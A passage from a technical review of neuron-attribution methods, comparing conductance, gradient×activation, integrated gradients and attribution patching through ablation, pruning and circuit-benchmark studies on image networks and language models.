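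### Is single-filter ablation a fair test?

Gradient×activation beat conductance on both networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues dismissed this result as an artefact of ablating filters one at a time, which they called "pretty much like computing a discrete gradient".

They are right about the mathematics. When an experimenter lowers one unit from its activation a to zero and leaves the rest of its layer alone, the output falls by

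$$\int_0^{a}\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,dy \;\approx\; a\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\bigg|_{y=a}$$

The left-hand side is the exact effect of the ablation, and the right-hand side is gradient×activation. The two are equal if the output's slope stays constant while the unit falls to zero. Conductance also uses slopes at points where all the other units are closer to their baseline values, and a single ablation doesn't involve these points.

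For example, suppose that F = y₁·y₂ + y₃, that the activations are 1, 1 and 0.5, and that all three rise in a straight line from zero:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| effect of ablating the unit alone | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| gradient×activation | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| conductance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gradient×activation predicts the effect of every ablation exactly. Conductance doesn't, because it splits the credit for the product of y₁ and y₂ between them, so ablating one unit at a time will always make it look worse on a network like this one.

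The objection also weakens the evidence for conductance. Any score that resembles a gradient times an activation does well under single ablation. Conductance resembles one because it adds up gradients times small changes in activation, while internal influence leaves out the activation and the activation score leaves out the gradient. Dhamdhere and colleagues still relied on the test to separate conductance from those two scores. The test shows that a score needs both factors, but if resemblance to gradient×activation accounts for the 0.92, it also accounts for much of the 0.79.

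Gradient×activation does not always predict the effect of ablation. In the two-unit network from the earlier comparison, it gave h₁ a score of zero because the output had reached its cap, although ablating h₁ lowered the output by 1. The correlation of 0.99 on the sentiment network suggests that this kind of saturation was rare there, at least when only one filter changed. The correlation of 0.92 for images is weaker evidence that saturation was rare, because a saturated filter would have a gradient×activation score near zero and would not be among the top ten filters by that score.

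### The value that replaces the activation

Setting the ablated filters to zero puts conductance at a further disadvantage, which Dhamdhere and colleagues didn't mention. Conductance measures a unit's contribution relative to the baseline input, but the unit's activation on that baseline, such as a black image or zero embeddings, need not be zero. For example, a ReLU with a positive constant term is active even when its input is zero.

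Take a unit with activation 3 on the actual input, 1 on the baseline input and 2.5 on average over a dataset, and let the output be F = 2y:

| value that replaces the activation | fall in the output | score that matches it |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 6 | gradient×activation |
| the baseline activation, 1 | 4 | conductance |
| the dataset average, 2.5 | 1 | neither |

The network is linear, so saturation and interactions between units have no effect here, and which score agrees with the ablation depends only on the replacement value. A fairer test of conductance would return units to their baseline activations and ablate many of them together so that the ablation no longer resembled a gradient.

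### Predicting the effect of many ablations at once

In July 2018, Shrikumar and colleagues ran an ablation test on a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a black image as the baseline. In each of the network's two convolutional layers, they selected the 10 per cent of units whose activations differed most from baseline and set them all to their baseline values at once. The output they explained was the top class's logit minus the average logit of all ten classes, because raising every logit equally does not change the softmax probabilities.

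They then calculated the error as the absolute difference between the actual change in this output and the sum of the ablated units' scores. If they had reset the whole layer, any complete score would have had zero error, apart from numerical error. The test therefore measures how closely a score's total matches the change in output when only part of the layer is reset. Unlike a correlation, it penalises scores that are all too large or all too small. It also tests every score on the same units.

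| score | mean error, first layer | mean error, second layer | running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 s |
| conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 s |
| gradient × change in activation | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT, default settings | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 s |

Shrikumar and colleagues don't say how large the actual changes in the output typically were, so the errors are only useful for comparing the scores with each other. Conductance was no better than a single gradient multiplied by the unit's change in activation, and it took 41 times as long with 10 steps and 79 times as long with 100. Using 100 steps instead of 10 didn't reduce the error, so inaccurate numerical integration wasn't the cause.

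Conductance had no advantage over a single gradient here, even though many units returned to their baseline values at once. This makes it harder to dismiss gradient×activation's earlier success as an artefact.

### Why the cheap score tied with conductance

The tie may occur because, in a ReLU network without bias terms, halving the input halves every activation and logit but leaves the gradients unchanged. Along the line from a black image to the actual image, each gradient is therefore constant and each activation rises linearly from zero. The integral in the conductance formula then reduces to the gradient times the activation, both taken at the actual image.

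DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same scores in this case, because from a baseline of zero its multiplier is 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one, like the gradient. If the constants in the MNIST network were small compared with its activations, all three scores would be nearly equal. Their errors were within 1 per cent of each other.

The scores differed in the two-unit network because its constants delay h₂ and cap the output. Larger constants, a baseline other than black, or functions that level off could make the scores differ in a real network too. Shrikumar and colleagues warned against generalising from the tie.

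DeepLIFT's default settings reduced the error by 8 per cent in the first layer and by 43 per cent in the second. These settings use the RevealCancel rule in the fully connected layers, where every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. The rule averages over positive and negative changes, which may bring it closer to the result of a joint ablation, in which some of the changes disappear and others remain. Shrikumar and colleagues still did not recommend DeepLIFT for every case, because its scores depend on how the network is implemented.

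### Why no score can predict every ablation

The two-unit network shows that some error is unavoidable. Its output is F = min(h₁ + h₂, 2), and the activations are 2 and 1 at the input and zero at the baseline:

| units returned to baseline | actual fall | sum of conductances | sum of DeepLIFT scores | gradient × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 1.5 | 4/3 | 0 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 0 |
| both | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

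A method that scores each unit and adds up the scores for a group would have to score h₁ at 1 and h₂ at 0 to predict the single ablations. It would then predict a fall of 1 for the pair, but the actual fall is 2. Either unit can partly make up for the loss of the other, so ablating both has a larger effect than the sum of the separate ablations.

This kind of redundancy is common in trained networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe their sentiment network as redundant because a relatively large number of filters influenced each prediction. Ablating one unit at a time underestimates the contribution of redundant filters. It also overestimates the contribution of units that only have an effect together, such as two units whose outputs are multiplied.

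Complete scores such as conductance are designed to add up to the change in output when the whole layer returns to its baseline values, while a single ablation measures the exact effect of removing one unit. In practice, people usually want to remove several units but not the whole layer. Someone deleting one filter can measure the effect directly, but someone choosing 50 filters out of 5,000 can't try every combination. A ranking is useful then, even though its scores won't add up to the exact effect of removing the chosen filters.

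### Pruning a layer in order of conductance

In 2022, Lundstrom and colleagues tested a ranking of units by average conductance in ResNet-152, a deep image network trained on ImageNet. They averaged each unit's conductance over the training images, using the network's confidence in the correct label as the output and a black image as the baseline. They then tracked the network's accuracy on test images as they set more and more of a layer's units to zero, in descending order of average conductance, in ascending order and in random order.

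They chose zero because a ReLU outputs zero when it doesn't detect its feature. In a footnote, they contrast this procedure with the ablations by Dhamdhere and colleagues, but setting a ReLU filter's constant to minus infinity also makes its output zero, so the two procedures should have the same effect on it. Resetting units to their baseline values, as Shrikumar and colleagues did, differs when those values aren't zero.

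In an early convolutional layer, the order in which units were removed made a large difference. Accuracy collapsed quickly when the units with the highest average conductance were removed first. When those with the lowest were removed first, the network generally stayed more accurate than it did under random pruning. The lowest average conductances can be negative, which means that those units tended to reduce confidence in the correct label. Removing them first can therefore do less damage than removing units at random.

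In the second-to-last layer, which is dense (fully connected), the order hardly mattered. Lundstrom and colleagues suggest that importance is spread evenly over this layer, as one might expect in a classifier with 1,000 categories. This could be true on average without being true of any single category. If each category depended on a few units of its own, every unit would have a similar average score, but some units would still be essential for recognising a particular category, such as lemons.

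Their class-specific experiment supports this reading. They averaged conductance over images of lemons only, pruned each layer by the new ranking and measured accuracy on lemons:

| layer | highest lemon scores removed first | lowest lemon scores removed first |
|---|---|---|
| dense | accuracy on lemons fell quickly | lemons did better than the median category, although under random pruning they did much worse |
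| convolutional | accuracy on lemons fell quickly | lemons became very accurate, while the median category fell below its level under random pruning |

Ranking units for a single class, lemons, identified units that mattered in the dense layer, where the general ranking had failed. These units mattered less to other classes, since accuracy on lemons fell faster than accuracy on the median category.

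The gain in accuracy from removing low-scoring units may reflect a bias towards the label instead of better recognition. Accuracy on the lemon category is the share of lemon images that the network labels "lemon", so it does not measure how often the network gives other images that label. A network that labelled every image "lemon" would score 100 per cent. Removing units that count against "lemon" makes the network more likely to choose that label, whatever the image shows. The falling accuracy of the median category fits this explanation.

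Lundstrom and colleagues compared conductance only with random order in these pruning experiments. The results show that average conductance helps identify which units a network needs, but ranking units by gradient×activation might have worked equally well. Given the two earlier studies, a comparison with gradient×activation would have been the most informative one to add.

### Ranking filters by accuracy after removal

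In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) instead built the ranking from ablations. They removed the filters of an image network in many random orders and scored each filter by the average change in accuracy when it was removed. This average estimates the filter's Shapley value, so it reflects how the filter interacts with others, including those in other layers. They object that scores based on IG capture only interactions between nearby layers and explain single predictions instead of the network's overall behaviour.

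The experiments removed a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of validation images. This stops the filter from passing on information about the particular image but keeps the average signal that the next layer receives, which setting the output to zero would change.

In a test on Inception-v3, which had 17,216 filters, removing the ten with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing 20 reduced it to 8 per cent. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. The 2018 study of GoogLeNet lacked this comparison with random removals. If GoogLeNet is similarly robust to them, the change of label after removing an average of 3.7 filters is unlikely to be due to chance.

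Ghorbani and Zou also compared their method with conductance and reported that theirs was better at finding the few most important filters. A reviewer for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, called the comparison unfair because the submitted version of *Neuron Shapley* (2020) used 25,000 images to estimate the Shapley values but only 100 to compute the conductances, fewer than one for each ImageNet class. The reviewer also considered the reported running times misleading because the shortcut that Shrikumar and colleagues had published makes conductance much faster to compute.

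The test itself also favoured Neuron Shapley, just as single ablations favoured gradient×activation. Neuron Shapley scores a filter by the average change in accuracy when it is removed, and the test measured accuracy after removing filters. Conductance divides up the output on individual images, and a filter can contribute a lot to a logit without being needed for the correct label. This is a good reason to use Neuron Shapley when accuracy after removal is what matters, if enough compute is available. On a smaller network with 2,976 filters, its fast version needed up to 10,000 samples for most filters.

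### Recent tests of related scores

In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used a measure related to conductance to score the filters in one layer of GoogLeNet or ResNet50 by their effect on a single filter in a later layer. The measure is straight-line layer IG, with the later filter in place of the network's output and zero as the baseline. For each later filter, they found the 50 image patches that activated it most strongly, ablated filters in the layer below, and counted how many of the 50 patches remained in its top 50.

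When they ablated one filter at a time, the correlation between its score and the change in this set was above 0.6 in every layer they tested, and almost perfect in some layers of ResNet50. The correlation declined as they ablated larger groups, up to 50 filters. This would be expected if the filters interact, since the predicted effect of a group was the sum of the absolute values of its members' scores.

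Cao and colleagues also compared their score with six other methods. Its correlations were higher than those of five methods and comparable to those of the sixth, Gradient SHAP, which also averages gradients between baselines and the input. The plain gradient was among those five, but gradient×activation wasn't included. The result supports integrating gradients inside an image network, but it doesn't show whether following the induced path, as conductance does, would improve the predictions.

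The pruning study *Optimal Brain Apoptosis* (2025) removed neurons from ResNet32 one at a time, ranked them by the resulting change in the network's loss, and compared this ranking with those produced by several pruning scores, none of them conductance. Ranking neurons from different layers together required putting the layers' scores on a common scale. Some scores agreed well with the ablation ranking under one scaling method and poorly under another.

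Conductance scores in different layers share a common scale because each layer's scores add up to the same change in the output when nothing bypasses the layer. But a layer that spreads this total over many filters will have fewer of them near the top of a combined ranking than a layer that concentrates it in a few. Dhamdhere and colleagues scored filters in nine layers of GoogLeNet and describe no adjustment for this. Which filters they removed first, and therefore the average of 3.7, may depend partly on how each layer divides its total.

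## Interventions on neurons in language models

To find out which neurons a language model uses for a task, researchers commonly score every neuron, suppress the highest-scoring ones and test the model again. Many say their score derives from conductance, but few compute conductance itself. Most use one of three other scores, which can rank the same neurons differently.

### Four scores that are easy to confuse

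Conductance moves the input embeddings in a straight line from a baseline to the actual text and tracks how the neurons respond. The other three scores work on the activations directly.

Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that help BERT, an early transformer, fill in the missing word in a factual sentence. Let P(w) be the probability of the correct word when a neuron has activation w, and let w̄ be its actual activation. Their score is

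$$\bar w\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

The text stays the same, and only the activation changes, rising from zero to its actual value. Gradient×activation keeps the factor w̄ but uses only the gradient at the actual activation.

Attribution patching takes two prompts and multiplies the gradient on the original one by the difference in the neuron's activation between them. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", which differ slightly but have different answers.

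A small example shows how the four scores differ. Suppose F = a·b², where the neurons a = 1 + x and b = x depend on one input. The actual input is x = 1, and x = 0 serves as both the baseline and the alternative prompt. The activations (a, b) are (1, 0) at the baseline and (2, 1) at the actual input, and the output rises from 0 to 2.

| score | a | b | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| conductance | 1/3 | 5/3 | 2 |
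| knowledge-neuron score, each neuron scaled alone | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| knowledge-neuron score, both neurons scaled together | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 |
| gradient×activation | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| attribution patching | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The formula of Dai and colleagues scales one neuron while the rest of its layer stays fixed. In that case the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

$$\bar w\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha = P(\bar w) - P(0)$$

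which is exactly the effect of ablating the neuron to zero. The integral needs many runs of the model to approximate a number that a single run with the neuron switched off would give.

In their released code, however, Dai and colleagues scale all the neurons in a layer together. One backward pass then gives the gradients for the whole layer, which makes the method practical, but the resulting score is different. It is straight-line layer IG with a baseline of zero for every neuron, so it splits credit among neurons that only have an effect together.

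Even this version differs from conductance. In the example, conductance starts from (1, 0), the activations that the baseline input produces, while the knowledge-neuron score starts from (0, 0), which no input produces. Conductance also follows the induced path, which is usually curved. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (Onami, Ma and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly describes conductance as integrating gradients along a straight line from a reference activation to the actual one.

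### Conductance in a search model

In *Which Neurons Matter in IR?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024) applied conductance itself to MonoBERT, using Shrikumar and colleagues' shortcut to compute it. MonoBERT is a cross-encoder, so it reads a search query and a passage together and judges whether the passage is relevant. They scored the outputs of all its linear transformations, including those inside the attention mechanism, and summed each neuron's conductance over all the tokens.

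No text is as obvious a baseline as a black image is for pictures, so they tested four candidates on 1,000 examples from MS MARCO, the collection of web searches on which MonoBERT was trained. A good baseline should make the model assign equal probabilities to "relevant" and "non-relevant". On the original texts, the two probabilities differed by 1 on average. Replacing every token with the padding token, a filler that carries no content, reduced the difference to 0.21. Replacing every embedding with zeros reduced it only to 0.67, and changing the query alone had no effect. They chose the padding baseline and used 100 steps.

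They then averaged the conductances over many query–passage pairs, separately for each label, and set the highest-scoring neurons to zero. To test the effect, they had MonoBERT rank each relevant passage against 20 others retrieved by keyword search. The table gives the percentage fall in nDCG@10, a measure of the quality of the top ten results, on MS MARCO queries. Negative numbers are improvements.

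| neurons set to zero | 0.01% of neurons | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| highest conductance for "non-relevant" | 2.4 | 42.9 | 52.1 |
| highest conductance for "relevant" | 3.1 | 4.9 | 8.9 |
| highest average over the two labels | −0.6 | 29.3 | 37.4 |
| random neurons from the same layers | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The smallest group has only about 20 neurons. Removing the top 1 per cent of neurons for "non-relevant" also reduced ranking quality by 48 per cent on average across five other collections, and the drop was statistically significant in all five. The figures for random neurons are averages over 50 draws. Because Vast and colleagues drew the random neurons from the same layers as the selected ones, the difference can't come from the choice of layers.

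The neurons for "relevant" are more puzzling, since removing them had no statistically significant effect. One possible reason is that a ranking depends only on how the passages score relative to each other. A neuron that raises every passage's relevance score by the same amount could have high conductance on each pair without changing their order.

Vast and colleagues also looked for neurons that scored highly on every dataset. Removing these had a smaller effect, at most about 12 per cent, but the groups were also smaller because they contained only neurons common to several lists. The study therefore doesn't show whether consistently high-scoring neurons matter less.

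The random control shows that conductance found neurons that the ranking depends on. The study didn't test gradient×activation or any other score, so we don't know whether a single gradient would have found them as well.

### Neurons for culture and law

Larger language models have millions of neurons, and most researchers who study them avoid integration to save compute. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) used gradient×activation in six models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. They justify it as an estimate of the effect of setting a neuron to zero.

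They scored neurons on multiple-choice questions about everyday life in 16 countries. A high score on such a question could have nothing to do with culture, because the neuron might help the model choose between options or recognise a country's name. They dealt with these possibilities in two ways:

1. They deleted the question, left only the answer options and the instructions, scored the neurons again, and subtracted this second score from the first.
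2. They wrote short passages in which the answer was simply a country mentioned in the text, and excluded the neurons that scored in the top 1 per cent on these.

The remaining culture neurons made up less than 1 per cent of each model's neurons. Yamamoto and colleagues selected them with questions about food, work and sport, and tested the models on education, family and holidays. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of two of the six models:

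| model and test | original | culture neurons suppressed | random neurons suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, culture | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, common sense | 79.7 | 75.1 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, culture | 60.2 | 32.2 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, common sense | 76.7 | 52.0 | 72.8 |

Guessing would score 25 per cent on the culture questions and 20 per cent on the common-sense ones. The random results are averages over ten draws. Gemma's accuracy fell mostly on the culture questions. Llama lost 25 percentage points on the common-sense questions as well, so its "culture neurons" clearly affected more than culture.

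The number of neurons to suppress came from a preliminary experiment on Gemma 3 12B that included the test questions. This makes the result for that model slightly less independent than it looks, but the other five models showed similar falls on the culture questions.

Yamamoto and colleagues also selected neurons by how often they activate on text about a particular culture, but suppressing those neurons hardly changed the models' scores. The team couldn't reproduce the findings of the paper that proposed this method, so differences in implementation may partly explain the small effect. Still, the result resembles the one from image networks, where activation barely predicted the effect of ablation.

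Onami and colleagues applied gradient×activation to seven models and seven tasks, including three legal ones. When they suppressed the highest-scoring 0.5 per cent of neurons for a task, accuracy on that task usually fell almost to zero. According to their text, suppressing the same number of randomly chosen neurons left performance almost unchanged.

Their figures don't fully support this. Suppressing random neurons lowered Gemma 3 12B's accuracy from 39.8 to 7.4 per cent on Swiss law exam questions but raised it from 28.5 to 51.6 per cent on Chinese legal questions. Changes this large in both directions suggest that the accuracy scores were unstable even without a targeted intervention. The random neurons also came from anywhere in the model, whereas the control in the search study matched the selected neurons layer by layer.

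Qwen3 8B's score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 78.8 per cent to zero. Each PIQA question has two possible answers, so a model that had lost all the relevant knowledge could still get about half of them right by guessing. Qwen3 8B had probably stopped producing usable answers at all, so the result is weak evidence about where it stores its knowledge of physics. Yamamoto and colleagues had tried to exclude neurons that handle the answer format, and their models stayed above chance on the culture questions.

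Results from other tasks also suggest that the legal study's selections included general-purpose neurons. In both Qwen models, suppressing the neurons selected for one task reduced accuracy on nearly all the others to almost zero. Onami and colleagues then identified the neurons that appeared in the top 0.5 per cent for all seven tasks. Llama 3.1 8B had 2,055 of these among its 5,570 selected neurons, while GPT-OSS 20B had none. They report that once they excluded the shared neurons, suppressing the rest harmed only the task used to select them.

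### Comparing two prompts

Attribution patching instead controls for answer format by comparing two prompts that have the same format. A neuron that responds only to the format has the same activation on both prompts, so its score is zero.

Han and colleagues used attribution patching on 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The output they explained was the difference between the logits of the two competing answers. For each task, they took the top 0.1 per cent of neurons and replaced their activations with those from the alternative prompt. They then tested the model on the other 45 tasks:

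| kind of task used to select the neurons | fall in accuracy on other tasks of that kind | fall on tasks of different kinds |
|---|---|---|
| language | 20.4 points | less than 0.5 |
| formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

This is a more demanding control than random neurons, most of which may do nothing important. Every group of neurons in the table is important for some task, so the comparison tests whether each group affects the right tasks. The replacement value also matches the score, because attribution patching estimates the effect of substituting the alternative activation rather than zero. Han and colleagues got similar results when they used zeros or average activations.

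### Does a neuron that changes an answer store the fact?

The suppression experiments show that certain answers depend on certain neurons. The name "knowledge neuron" suggests that those neurons also store the facts, which the experiments don't show.

Niu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, dispute this interpretation. They found that the same editing methods also work on grammatical patterns, such as agreement between words. They concluded that the feed-forward weights may store complex patterns that influence what a model writes, but that these patterns are not knowledge.

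A neuron can affect how well a model recalls a fact without representing that fact. For example, a neuron might make the word "Paris" more likely in any text about France. Suppressing it would make the model worse at naming the capital of France, and amplifying it would make the model better. But the neuron would also raise the probability of "Paris" in a sentence about the largest city in France or the site of the Louvre, so it wouldn't represent the fact that Paris is the capital.

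Dai and colleagues tried to filter out neurons that respond to wording by expressing each fact in several ways and keeping only the neurons that scored highly on many of the versions. This would remove a neuron that reacts to one particular phrase, but not a hypothetical "Paris" neuron tied to the answer, because the answer is the same in every version.

The culture study provides some evidence that neurons can do more than promote single answers. Neurons selected on food, work and sport also affected other topics and tests of etiquette and social values. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy on the etiquette test fell from 58.5 to 52.0 per cent. Yamamoto and colleagues also found that the highest-scoring culture neuron had a positive score on only 29 per cent of the questions. They took this as a sign that the neuron encodes particular concepts rather than a general signal that the topic is culture.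 But a neuron that promotes a varied group of words could produce the same pattern, so this doesn't fully answer the objection.

Han and colleagues considered a similar explanation for their results. Tasks of one kind share vocabulary, and the neurons they have in common might only represent the words. They tested this by repeating the analysis on GPT-2, an older model that can represent the words' meanings but can't solve the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from reasoning, but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other, so vocabulary alone probably doesn't explain the separation in the stronger models. This is evidence that the neurons take part in solving the tasks, but it doesn't locate any particular fact.

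Conductance is open to the same objection as the other scores, because a neuron can pass on information that is stored elsewhere.

### How integration performs on circuit benchmarks

To find out which score is best, researchers need to test several on the same model and tasks, because a comparison with random neurons can't show this. Mueller and colleagues (2025) created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark partly for this purpose. It tests how well each method finds a circuit, a small set of components that can do the task largely without the others. The components are whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, not single neurons.

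Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, ran conductance and many alternatives on the benchmark's 12 combinations of task and model. The evaluation works as follows:

1. Rank all the components by score.
2. Keep the top k as they are on the original prompt, and replace the activations of the rest with those from an alternative prompt.
3. Measure the difference between the logits of the two prompts' answers. Rescale it so that it equals 0 when every component has been replaced and 1 when none has. This is the circuit's faithfulness.
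4. Repeat for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the components, and calculate the area under the curve of faithfulness against size.

CPR is the benchmark's name for this area. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A random ranking scores about 0.25, the area of the triangle under its faithfulness curve, which stays near 0 until half the components are included and then rises to 1. Skip connections break completeness for individual components, but that doesn't matter here because the evaluation uses only the ranking.

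Several of the methods integrate gradients, but most of those don't compute conductance. The benchmark's usual IG score is the average gradient over a series of blended inputs, multiplied by the component's total change in activation. This shortcut gave h₂ the wrong score in the network worked by hand. Arora and colleagues call conductance the correct version and the usual score "technically mathematically incorrect".

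They also introduced a second measure, compactness, because CPR gives most of its weight to large circuits. Compactness records how often the circuit still prefers the right answer, and it gives small circuits more weight. The table shows the average scores on the benchmark's validation set:

| method | CPR | compactness |
|---|---|---|
| attribution patching | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| conductance | 0.83 | 0.29 |
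| average gradient × total change, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| average gradient × total change, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| average gradient × total change, 30 steps | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| replacing one component at a time | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Node Pruning, a learned mask | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| DBM, a learned mask | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, a learned mask | 2.06 | 0.48 |

The paper lists attribution patching as input×gradient, but its formula uses the difference between two prompts.

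Conductance did much better than a single gradient but less well than ten-step integration. It probably trailed the latter because it used fewer steps, since its listed compute corresponds to only five steps per example. At five steps, both conductance and the usual IG score were at or near the random level for Qwen2.5 0.5B on two tasks. With ten steps, the usual IG score rose from 0.25 to 1.37 on one task and to 1.02 on the other. Arora and colleagues don't report conductance with ten steps.

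They infer from the similar averages that the two ways of integrating agree closely in practice, and suggest that activations change by about the same amount at each step. The evidence for this is limited. The averages can be similar because both methods fail, as they did for Qwen. The methods also differed on Llama's addition task, where conductance scored 0.26 and the usual score 0.48. A comparison at 10 or 30 steps would be more informative.

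Using several gradients instead of one made a large difference here, unlike in the digit-recognition network tested by Shrikumar and colleagues, where a single gradient did as well as conductance. Saturation may explain this, because attention uses a softmax, whose gradient becomes very small when one token receives nearly all the weight. A method called GIM corrects for this by softening the softmax during the backward pass, and it also makes some other adjustments. With one backward pass per example and no integration, GIM had a CPR of 1.31, about the same as ten-step IG. If saturation is the main problem, integrating along a path is one of several ways to address it.

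Replacing one component at a time measures each component's separate effect exactly, but it produced worse circuits than ten-step IG and took far more compute. As in the image networks, the effect of removing one unit poorly predicts the effect of removing many together. Gradients from the middle of the path are computed with all the components partly changed, which is closer to the situation in a circuit.

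Learned masks adjust the scores based on the circuits they produce. Matryoshka Attribution starts with equal scores for all components. At each training step, it chooses a random circuit size and blends each component's activation with its alternative value, keeping more of the original where the score is higher. It then changes the scores to improve the output. Arora and colleagues prove that the average first step, under plain gradient descent, is a form of IG that gives more weight to the middle of the path. With learning turned off, CPR was 1.33, almost the same as for ten-step IG, so nearly all of the method's advantage comes from the later steps.

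They also connect this advantage to a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), who showed that attribution methods which are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to changes. Learned masks are neither complete nor linear, and they are trained directly on the quantity of interest.

The metric accounts for part of the advantage. Faithfulness can rise above 1 if a method leaves out components that work against the right answer, because the logit difference then becomes larger than in the full model. Learned masks are trained to make this difference large, so a CPR of 2.06 partly measures how much the circuit inflates it. On compactness, which ignores the size of the difference, Matryoshka Attribution was only just ahead of ten-step IG, and the other two learned masks were well behind.

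The exaggeration is greater when the benchmark scores connections between components instead of the components. For connections, Matryoshka Attribution reached an average CPR of 6.59, compared with 1.61 for ten-step IG. Hanna and colleagues (2024) introduced the IG score for connections in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* and found that it produced more faithful circuits than a single gradient did, although both methods recovered many of the components that earlier researchers had found by intervention.

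Arora and colleagues also tested attribution methods on individual feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Matryoshka Attribution again had the highest CPR, while ten-step IG was competitive on compactness. They didn't test conductance this way, so its rankings of single neurons in a large language model still haven't been compared directly with those of other methods.

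## What high-conductance units reveal about classes, words and tasks

The interventions above tested whether a network's output depends on its high-scoring units. Researchers have also used such units to predict the class of an image or question, and inspected the images and sentences on which particular units score highly.

These methods support different conclusions. A unit can predict a class without affecting the network's output. For example, a filter that responds to water could help distinguish photographs of boats from photographs of dogs even if the network gave it no weight. Knowing how much a unit contributes to the output also doesn't reveal what the unit responds to.

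### Recognising a class from a few filters

Dhamdhere and colleagues reasoned that if a filter is consistently important for images of bananas, it should help to identify bananas. They tested this idea on GoogLeNet as follows:

1. Choose five ImageNet labels and about 50 images of each, with 30 for ranking the filters and 20 for testing.
2. Score every filter on the ranking images and combine its scores for each label.
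3. Keep the k filters with the highest combined score for any label.
4. Train a linear classifier to name the label from those k filters alone, and measure its accuracy on the test images.

They repeated the test for four sets of labels: five breeds of dog, five kinds of water vessel, and two sets chosen at random. The table gives the percentage accuracy over all four sets. Guessing would score about 20%.

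| score used to choose the filters | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conductance | 68.85 | 81.58 | 85.99 | 87.79 |
| gradient×activation | 56.94 | 76.01 | 79.74 | 84.39 |
| internal influence | 48.50 | 62.23 | 71.37 | 72.50 |
| activation | 46.52 | 48.51 | 55.81 | 60.45 |

Activation probably did badly because a filter that fires strongly on every image has high activation for all five labels, which doesn't help distinguish them. Conductance is high only if the filter also raised the score of the predicted label.

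Conductance's lead over gradient×activation is convincing with five filters, at about 40 test images, but with 20 filters it is only about 11 images. Dhamdhere and colleagues give separate results for the water vessels and one of the random sets, where conductance led by eight and five images, so gradient×activation must have been slightly ahead on the other two sets combined.

Conductance came second in only one of the published comparisons. With 15 filters, internal influence scored 71.95 per cent on water vessels and conductance scored 70.73 per cent. These scores are consistent with 59 and 58 correct answers on a test set of 82 images, a difference of one image.

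The image test also pools filters from nine layers. Filters in later layers tend to be more class-specific, so a score that gave later layers higher values would do well on this test even if it ranked the filters within each layer poorly.

A second test, which Dhamdhere and colleagues added in the conference version, avoids this problem because its network has only one convolutional layer. The network reads a question about a Wikipedia table and predicts whether the answer is a number, a date, a yes or no, a piece of text or a list. They used 2,265 questions to choose the filters and 566 to test the linear classifier:

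| score used to choose the filters | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conductance | 86.58 | 91.45 | 93.15 | 93.64 |
| gradient×activation | 73.16 | 90.40 | 91.95 | 91.38 |
| internal influence | 80.58 | 85.24 | 85.59 | 91.45 |
| activation | 54.17 | 84.89 | 91.53 | 92.09 |

Conductance again leads clearly with five filters, but with 20 it is ahead of activation by only about nine questions. Activation came second here, although it barely predicted the effect of ablation in a sentiment network of almost the same design. Filters can evidently predict a class well even when the score used to select them is a poor measure of their importance.

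Both tests show that high-conductance filters correlate with classes, and that a handful of them carry much of the information needed to tell five classes apart. But the linear classifier replaces everything above those filters, so only the ablations can provide evidence that the network itself relies on them.

### Average scores for a class

The sign of a unit's average score for a class shows whether the unit tends to raise or lower the network's confidence in that class. *Explainability Tools Enabling Deep Learning in Future In-Situ Real-Time Planetary Explorations* (2022) computes these averages over many images, using straight-line layer IG to score the units of a dense layer.

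The paper also computes this average over only the images that belong to the category, which can change the result. For example, a unit that responds to yellow fruit might seem useful on images of lemons, even though it also raises the network's confidence in "lemon" on images of bananas. These averages measure how units affect a class score, not just how they correlate with it, but they don't show what the units respond to.

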